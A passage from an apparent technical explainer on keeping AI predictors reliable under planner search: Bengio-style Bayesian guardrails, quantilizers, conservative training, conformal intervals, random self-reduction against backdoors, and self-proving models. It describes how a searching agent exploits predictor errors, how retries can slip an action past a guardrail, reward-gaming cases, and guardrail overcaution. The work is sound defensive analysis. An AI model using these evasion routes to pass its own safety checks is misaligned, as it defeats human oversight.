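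Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, so nobody can check that κ is small enough. If each bit of description halves the weight, a ten-bit theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, and a 5% failure probability requires κ below about 1/20,000. A 100-bit theory requires κ below about 4 × 10^-32. A theory of the whole world would need far more than 100 bits, so the guardrail might have to evaluate a huge number of unlikely theories before approving anything.

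The bounds also require exact posterior weights and exact predictions from every theory, but a trained network only approximates these. If training never found the second flood theory, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is 1%, and the guardrail approves the field. Bengio and colleagues say approximating the list of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The listing for Bengio's GS AI seminars talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, includes the question of whether training such an estimator could itself create loopholes where it is too optimistic about harm.

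Random errors in the theories' predictions would tend to make the guardrail too strict, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. A planner has the opposite effect, because it searches for actions on which even the highest estimate is low. The proof covers this search when the estimates are exact. When a network produces the estimates, Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, especially if the agent proposing the actions has learned to exploit those errors.

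### A machine that explodes when it pays too much

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features pay, and a lever's average reward is the number of paying features it has. Each pull adds random noise to the reward. If the reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is set near the average reward of the best lever in a typical game, so the most attractive levers also tend to be the most dangerous.

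There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. The agent learns from each reward and favours levers it expects to give high rewards. The guardrail removes any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit C. A game lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail removes every lever. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

For comparison, one guardrail had access to the hidden list and could calculate each risk exactly. With a small C it allowed almost no explosions, but with C = 0.1 explosions were common, because the risks added up over repeated pulls. If every pull carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%.

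The guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average prevented all explosions when C was small. With a larger C it allowed many, and the agent generally earned less than with the guardrail that had the list. Results for the method of Proposition 4.5 depended strongly on κ. With κ near 1, the method used few theories, rarely refused a lever and allowed many explosions. It refused almost everything when κ was near 0, which left few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The method of Proposition 3.3 was about as strict as the Proposition 4.5 method with a very small κ, although its assumption of independent data didn't hold in this game.

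The researchers also measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem guarantees this at least 90% of the time if κ is about 0.0001, and guarantees nothing if κ is above 0.001. In practice, larger values of κ did much better than the guarantee. But a guardrail with a large κ usually underestimated the danger of levers with a true risk of 50%, where errors mattered most. Its overall record was good because most of its overestimates were on safer levers.

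### Useful plans refused

A stricter guardrail also refuses more safe plans. Suppose the risk scores of safe and harmful schedules are each normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are 4.4 standard deviations apart. A threshold that misses one harmful schedule in 1,000 refuses about 10% of the safe ones. Tightening it to miss one in a million raises that to about 65%. The company would accept this if it had thousands of good safe schedules to choose from, but a hospital with only two possible treatments for a patient might not.

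Considering more theories also makes a guardrail reject more safe plans. Suppose each plausible theory wrongly predicts harm from 1% of safe plans, independently of the others. A guardrail that rejects a plan if any theory predicts harm then approves 37% of safe plans with 100 theories and 0.004% with 1,000. The predictions of real theories agree much more than this, because the theories must fit the same data. But some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from a harmless, untried action.

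Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this overcaution. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour for the agent. Demonstrations would help most with familiar actions, but planners are often useful because they propose actions that no mentor has taken.

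## Remedies that keep a guarantee when the question is chosen

A stricter guardrail makes errors rarer, but the planner can still search for the ones that remain. Designers can also restrict the search, so that errors rare among ordinary options stay fairly rare among those the planner picks.

### Picking at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a restriction in 2015. Her method, called a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks the actions by predicted value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those with probability proportional to γ.

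Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative. The quantilizer drops the lower-ranked actions and scales up the probabilities of the others by 1/q, so its probability p(a) of picking a is at most γ(a)/q. Therefore

E_p[c] = Σ_a p(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a γ(a) · c(a) = E_γ[c]/q.

With q = 1%, the expected cost is at most 100 times what it would be if the planner drew an action from γ. If one in 100,000 actions drawn from γ is disastrous, the quantilizer's chance of choosing a disastrous action is at most one in 1,000. This holds even if all the hidden costs fall on the most attractive actions. The guarantee is the density-ratio bound with C = 1/q, so it also covers the Predictor's errors. If the approximation gap averages 0.001 over γ, the expected gap for the quantilizer's choice is at most 0.1 with q = 1%, or 0.01 with q = 10%.

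Keeping the best of 100 random draws has the same limit on cost as the quantilizer with q = 1%, but its pick averages about the 99.0th percentile of predicted value, while the quantilizer's averages the 99.5th. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, reports that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with that limit.

A program can quantilize without listing every action. It draws 10,000 actions from γ, ranks them, and picks one of the top 100 at random. An action a appears 10,000 · γ(a) times on average, and each copy has at most a 1% chance of being picked, so p(a) is again at most 100 · γ(a).

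In the guardrail example, the delivery company had a 63% chance of carrying out a harmful schedule, because its guardrail missed one harmful schedule in 1,000 and the company always took the most profitable schedule that passed. If the company instead picks at random from the most profitable 1% of the approved schedules, the risk falls to about 0.1%, because that group contains about 990 schedules and on average one of them is harmful. Without the guardrail, the quantilizer would not have helped, because the top 1% of the full list is all harmful schedules.

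The guarantee covers a single choice. If the company repeats the procedure with fresh schedules on 1,000 days, the chance of at least one harmful day is about 64%. Choosing a plan step by step is worse, because a program that takes the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 10^10 times as likely as it was under γ, and the harm may depend on the whole sequence. Quantilizing once over complete plans keeps the factor at ten. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

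### When the trusted distribution is not good enough

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also asks where the trusted distribution γ would come from. Human behaviour is a natural source. One benefit is that a quantilizer will rarely hand its task to a ruthless optimizer if people rarely do, even though this would be a very effective way to get a high score. However, a quantilizer never takes an action to which γ gives zero probability, so a chemist who draws γ from known molecules won't get a new one.

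Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens when hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose the true value of an action is its predicted value plus a hidden part I, and the average of I over γ is at least −k. If I is never positive, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q, as before. If I can be as high as c, the guarantee weakens to

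E_p[I] ≥ −k/q − c · (1 − q)/q.

With q = 1%, k = 0 and c = 1, a quantilizer's average hidden loss could be 99. In the worst case, 99% of ordinary actions are each one unit better than predicted and the top 1% are each 99 units worse, so the average over γ is zero. If hidden benefits and losses have no limits, only drawing directly from γ keeps a guarantee. If losses have a limit but benefits don't, either full optimization or plain imitation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. This weakness doesn't affect the bound on the Predictor's errors, because the approximation gap can't be negative. It does matter to a planner who cares about a plan's real value.

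The blog post *when to use quantilization* explains why the guarantee is lost if the planner maximizes as usual, with a penalty subtracted for unusual actions. The planner still chooses one particular action, and all the hidden harm could come from that action.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a car should reach a finish line quickly, but its score rewards being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot should keep moving without falling, but its score rewards leaning forward. In the third, a pinball program can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Agents trained to maximize these scores scored highly but did badly at the real task every time.

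Carey's quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than those agents in all three tasks. Compared with imitating every demonstration, the quantilizer that imitated the top 1% did substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. It also assumes exact sampling from γ, whereas these networks learned from 380 to 3,835 demonstrations and copied them imperfectly.

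Designers must also decide how far to limit the search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a family of methods that includes best-of-n, the true reward has at most one turning point as the search gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Developers who can measure the true reward at a few strengths can therefore easily locate the best stopping point. But *MONA* (2025) points out that it is hard to choose the right strength of a restriction if the overseer can't tell when the system is exploiting an error.

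*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because it limits all of an agent's planning, including the useful part. It describes shortening the planning horizon as more promising. *MONA* does this by training an agent only on near-term outcomes and an overseer's approval. This removes the incentive for tricks that take many steps to work, but a planner can still exploit an error in one step. For a Predictor used on high-stakes decisions, the performance lost through weaker optimization may well be acceptable. A chemist who tests 100 molecules from the top 1%, for example, loses little by not insisting on the highest score.

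### Training on the queries a search finds

Trabucco and colleagues leave the search alone and change the network. In their Conservative Objective Models, or COMs, each training step starts from a known design and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network. Training then pushes down the prediction at the end point and pushes up predictions on the known designs. The objective is

½ · E_D[(f(x) − y)²] + α · (E_μ[f(x)] − E_D[f(x)]),

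where f is the network, y is a measured score, D is the dataset and μ is the distribution of end points. The first term is ordinary squared error. The weight α determines the amount of caution. If α is too small, the network still overrates the end points. If it is too large, the network rates every new design below the known ones and the search goes nowhere.

Their main theoretical result is that, with a large enough α, the network doesn't overestimate the end points on average:

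E_μ[f(x)] ≤ E_μ[v(x)],

where v is the true value. The proof tracks how an update at one point changes predictions at similar points, and shows that the downward push outweighs the upward push on average over the end points. It treats the network as extremely wide, so that small updates change its predictions in an almost linear way. It also assumes that the true function can't change too abruptly and that the learned function can change faster than the true one.

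The abstract makes a stronger claim, a lower bound on the true value of unfamiliar inputs, but this bound also holds only on average, so it can fail for an input selected for its high prediction. Suppose one end point has a predicted value of 10 and a true value of 2, and another has a predicted value of 0 and a true value of 9. The average prediction is 5 and the average true value is 5.5, so the inequality holds. A planner who chooses the first end point for its higher prediction still overestimates its value by 8.

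Nobody knows in advance how large α has to be, either. Trabucco and colleagues limit how far the average prediction at the end points can exceed the average on known designs. The limit is half a standard deviation of the scores for continuous designs and two for discrete ones such as DNA sequences. This makes training easier to tune, but the network can stay within the limit and still overrate the end points if they are worse than the known designs.

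In tests where each method could try 128 designs and count the best, COMs had an average score of 0.985 on a common scale over seven tasks, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.852 for ascent on the average of several networks. COMs were also the only method to beat the best known design on every task. The median of the 128 designs, which the table gives for six of the tasks, is more informative for someone who can test only one.

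| Task | Best design in the data | Median, plain network | Median, COMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| DNA that raises gene expression | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty, another four-legged robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

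Conservative training prevented the plain network's worst failures on the robots, but it did somewhat worse on two tasks where the plain search already worked. Avoiding overestimates doesn't necessarily lead the search to a good design, since on three of the six tasks the typical COMs design was still worse than the best one already in the data.

### Why new searches find new errors

The protection also depends on how the user searches. Trabucco and colleagues use the same number of ascent steps in training and in the final search, so that the search stays in the region where the network was trained to predict conservatively. A user who takes 5,000 steps, starts from an unusual design or uses another algorithm can leave that region.

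A more general approach is to include the search's queries in the training distribution. Suppose half of all training queries come from the old distribution π and half from a planner's search. Every query is then at most twice as likely in the search as in training, so an average gap of ε in training guarantees an average gap of at most 2ε on the search's queries. However, once training has corrected the errors that the search found, running the same search again leads to different queries, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

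Developers can repeat the process, each time running the search on the newest network, adding the queries it finds to the collection and retraining. For some well-behaved training methods, results from online learning imply that if some network of the chosen size is accurate on every query collected, at least one network in the series will eventually be accurate on the queries the search finds when run on it. Large neural networks don't strictly meet the conditions, and the result covers only the search that the developers ran.

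Adversarial training does the same with an attacker's search, adding the inputs that fool the network to the training data with their correct answers. KataGo went through rounds of this training and still lost most games to a newly trained attacker. According to *MONA*, repairing errors as they appear assumes designers can find a fix that removes the problem without breaking the system. Trabucco and colleagues note that another common defence, making the network's output change more smoothly, may be ineffective when the true function isn't smooth. For example, the chance that a drug is toxic can jump when one atom changes.

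The posterior defines a correct answer to every query, so developers could also choose training queries on which the Predictor contradicts itself or differs from its own slower calculations. This should find many errors, but not those the Predictor makes consistently. For example, the network that missed the second flood theory could still give consistent answers about the riverside field.

The formal paper by Bengio and colleagues also restricts the choice of training queries. If two futures are interchangeable under consequence-invariance, π, which weights the training queries, must give a query about one future the same weight as the matching query about the other. So if developers added the queries that a planner would use to bring about one of these futures, they would also have to add the matching queries about the other.

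Another remedy, which takes less work, is to leave the network unchanged and lower its scores on unfamiliar options when selecting. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n using a method based on random network distillation, which trains a second network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs. The second network copies badly on unfamiliar inputs, so its error measures unfamiliarity. The paper proves that the resulting penalty improves on ordinary best-of-n in linear and two-layer models, in a setting it describes as a simplified abstraction. The penalty can't help with errors on options that look familiar.

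### Declining to answer

A predictor that may abstain needs to be accurate only on the queries it answers. Bengio and colleagues propose that the Scientist AI system withhold an answer when releasing it seems too risky, when the system's uncertainty is large, or when the data don't establish clearly enough what a statement means.

The earlier proposal by Bengio and colleagues to reject contradictory or nearly impossible contexts blocks one easy way to reach queries on which training gives little guidance. But improbable contexts aren't always strange. A medical record with 40 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, has a probability of about one in a trillion. A rule that rejected every context with a probability below one in a billion would reject this ordinary record. A better rule would reject contexts that are improbable for their length, but the system would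 still have to use the Predictor to estimate that probability. An adversary could then look for an odd context to which the Predictor wrongly assigns a normal probability for its length.

Conformal prediction gives abstention a firmer basis. Suppose developers record the network's error on each of 99 queries with known answers that it didn't train on. If a new query comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. An interval extending that far on either side of the prediction therefore contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee requires no assumption about the network, and the system can abstain whenever the interval is too wide to be useful.

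A planner breaks the assumption that the new query comes from the same distribution as the known data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to designs that an algorithm picks using the trained model. The extended method weights each known design by how likely the algorithm would have been to pick it if the model had been trained on the other data. The intervals then keep their stated coverage for designs drawn from the algorithm's own distribution.

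The price depends on the density ratio. In a simplified version where the search doesn't depend on the 99 known answers, each of these gets a weight equal to its density ratio, which averages 1. The new design gets a weight w. A 90% interval becomes infinitely wide when the new design holds more than a tenth of the total weight:

w/(99 + w) > 0.1, or w > 11.

With about 10,000 known answers, the limit rises to about 1,100. A planner that always takes the highest prediction from a continuous range has an infinite density ratio, so the method requires the planner to choose with some randomness. A quantilizer also chooses with some randomness, and its designer caps its density ratio in advance.

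The coverage is also an average over designs. If a user computes 90% intervals for 20 designs and keeps the one whose interval looks best, the chance that this interval is wrong could be far above 10%. The method also needs true answers. A laboratory can measure how brightly a protein glows, but nobody can compute the posterior probability of rain. Developers could use the actual weather instead, but the method would then give a set of outcomes such as "dry" or "dry or wet", which doesn't bound the approximation gap.

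Abstention always gives up some usefulness. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the two extremes for fields such as medicine. A doctor who ignores every prediction avoids the risks of using them but gains nothing from them, while one who always maximizes expected benefit will sometimes cause serious complications. The choice is especially awkward for a planner, because unusual options are the most likely to have large errors and are also the main reason to search.

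### Deliberating before answering

On a query that matters, the Scientist AI system can use its slower mode and average over the unstated facts that the Explainer proposes. If it samples K sets of truth values for those facts, z_1, …, z_K, the answer is

(1/K) · Σ_k Q(y | x, z_k).

If the samples have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 25 of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.02. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the samples share. If the Explainer never proposes the second theory of flooding, every sample gives a risk of 1% for the riverside field, and so does the average.

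Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. The Predictor judges every statement the Explainer proposes, so a search can target the Predictor's errors on those statements too. Small errors can also build up along an argument. If a disaster requires ten events in a row, each with a 95% chance given the ones before it, its probability is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the Predictor gives each event a 90% chance instead, its estimate for the disaster is about 35%, even though each step is off by only five points.

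Bengio and colleagues reply that if an argument is plausible at every step but reaches a harmful false conclusion, the probabilities must contradict each other somewhere, and training penalizes contradictions. This should make deliberate deception harder, but the penalty for contradictions on rare queries is still small.

Random sampling can help an attacker who is allowed to try again. Suppose the correct risk of an action is 5%, and a guardrail approves the action only if the estimated risk is below 3%. If deliberation produces estimates normally distributed around 5% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a single attempt passes 16% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts passes 82% of the time. The system could prevent this by storing its answer to each query or by reusing the same random numbers when a query is repeated, but an attacker could still rephrase the query.

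The most valuable thing deliberation produces may be the list of statements behind an answer. The builder's engineer could read the list, notice that it leaves out how the river behaved in the last century, and ask again. This check is practical for the option a planner selects, though not for the millions it rejects.

### Randomizing the question

For some functions, a technique called random self-reduction can turn a predictor that is right on average into one that is reliable on every input, without retraining.

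Suppose a function f takes a list of whole numbers from 0 to 96, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds the results, with all arithmetic modulo 97. Such a function is linear, so f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any two lists. A network g computes f correctly on 99% of all lists, and an adversary has found a list x in the other 1%. Instead of asking for g(x), a small program picks a list r uniformly at random and returns

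g(x + r) − g(r).

If both answers are right, this equals f(x). The list r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, because adding the fixed list x only reorders the possible lists. Each answer therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%. This bound holds for every x, including the one the adversary chose.

Repetition reduces the error further. The program can draw 11 independent lists r and take the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least six trials fail. The chance of that is at most

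Σ_{k=6}^{11} C(11, k) · 0.02^k · 0.98^(11−k) ≈ 2.7 × 10^-8,

or about 3 in 100 million. It takes 22 calls to the network. With 21 trials and 42 calls, the chance falls to about 6 in 100 trillion, so even an adversary who asks a billion questions will almost certainly find no error.

The network still makes the same errors, but the adversary no longer decides which inputs reach it. This holds only if the adversary chooses x before the program draws r and cannot predict r. Otherwise, the adversary could choose x so that x + r is a list the network gets wrong.

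The same repair works for polynomials but takes more calls. For a cubic polynomial, the program requests the values at x + r, x + 2r, x + 3r and x + 4r, then finds the unique cubic through the four answers and evaluates it at x. Each of the four inputs is individually uniformly random, so the chance of an error is at most 4%.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to backdoors. It shows that a user may be able to remove a backdoor even if nobody can feasibly detect it. If the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, the user can query the suspect network at random points and combine the results. The secret trigger then has no effect, because the network never receives the input that contains it. The method needs only the network's answers, not its parameters.

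The repair depends on knowing how answers to different questions relate. Nobody knows how to write "Will it rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030?" as a combination of two questions that each look, on their own, like a random draw from the training distribution. Randomly rephrasing the question doesn't achieve this, because every version is about the same day and will probably share the same error. The laws of probability connect some questions, for example by requiring the chances of rain and no rain to add up to one, but those questions are also about the same day.

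Where the structure does exist, a neural network may be unnecessary. A linear function of 1,000 numbers has only 1,000 weights, which ordinary statistics can estimate. The technique is therefore more useful as evidence that worst-case guarantees are possible in principle than as a practical way to fix the Predictor.

### Checking each answer

Users don't need to trust a predictor if they can check its answers. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. They train a model to produce an answer and evidence for it, and a separate, simple program called the verifier accepts or rejects the answer. In the general form of the method, the verifier can send the model a series of random queries before accepting or rejecting.

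One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the model can prove it with the equation

6 = 3 · 30 − 1 · 84.

The verifier first checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 1 × 84, which equals 6, so none can be larger than 6. The verifier needs only a few divisions and multiplications, and it doesn't matter how the model found the numbers 3 and −1.

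The guarantee has two parts. On average over the training distribution, the model usually gives a correct answer and convinces the verifier. On any input, no model can convince the verifier of a wrong answer, except with a small probability if the verifier uses random questions. The verifier will therefore almost always reject the wrong answers that an adversary finds by searching for the model's mistakes. If the chance of fooling the verifier is 2^-40 per attempt, the chance that at least one of a billion attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. Average accuracy still determines how often the model is useful, but it no longer determines how often an accepted answer is wrong.

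This remedy gives the strongest guarantee of any here, but it requires a precise statement and a way to verify it. Claims about programs and theorems often meet these requirements, but claims about tomorrow's weather or the long-term effect of a new drug do not.

The statement "given these data, the posterior probability of rain is below 0.1" is mathematical, but interactive proofs cannot currently verify it in practice. Since about 1990, computer scientists have known how to verify a sum with exponentially many terms by asking a prover random questions, provided an explicit polynomial gives the terms. For 300 unstated yes-or-no facts, this takes only about 300 rounds of questions. However, the prover has to compute enormous partial sums exactly, which nobody can do for the posterior, and nobody has written a realistic set of theories about the world as such a polynomial.

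When no proof is available, a fresh measurement can sometimes replace it. Suppose a planner has searched a billion procedures for one with a high success rate. If an engineer tries the chosen procedure 185 times, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% chance that the observed success rate is within ten percentage points of the true one. The number of trials doesn't depend on how many procedures the planner considered, because the new results didn't influence the choice. If the procedure fails and the planner proposes another, the engineer has to test that one with new trials and allow for the number of proposals tested. Chemists already test predictions about molecules this way, but testing can't protect against a plan whose first failure would be catastrophic.

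### Guarantees and their costs

Designers can combine several of these remedies, as the delivery company did with a quantilizer and a guardrail.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Expected error at most 1/q times the average over the trusted distribution | Low average error over that distribution; a single choice | Gives up the very best options |
| Conservative Objective Models | Average prediction at the search's end points no higher than the average true value | A very wide network, enough caution, and the same search as in training | May underrate good new designs |
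| Repeated training on a search's queries | Low average error on that search's own queries, for at least one network in the series | Correct training targets and a well-behaved training method | Many rounds of retraining; other searches remain uncovered |
| Rejecting improbable contexts | None by itself | Accurate estimates of a context's probability | Refuses some ordinary but detailed questions |
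| Conformal intervals for chosen designs | The interval contains the true value at a set rate, averaged over designs | Measured answers and a known density ratio | Wide intervals, or much more data |
| Run-time deliberation | Random errors shrink in proportion to 1/√K; shared errors don't | Independent errors across samples | K times the computation, or more |
| Random self-reduction | A correct answer on every input with high probability | A linear or low-degree polynomial function, and randomness the adversary can't predict | 22 calls per answer in the linear example |
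| Self-proving model | Almost no chance of accepting a wrong answer on any input | A precise statement and a sound verifier | No answer when the model can't find a proof |
| Fresh measurement of the chosen option | An estimate that selection hasn't biased | A safe way to test before committing | Time and money for every test |
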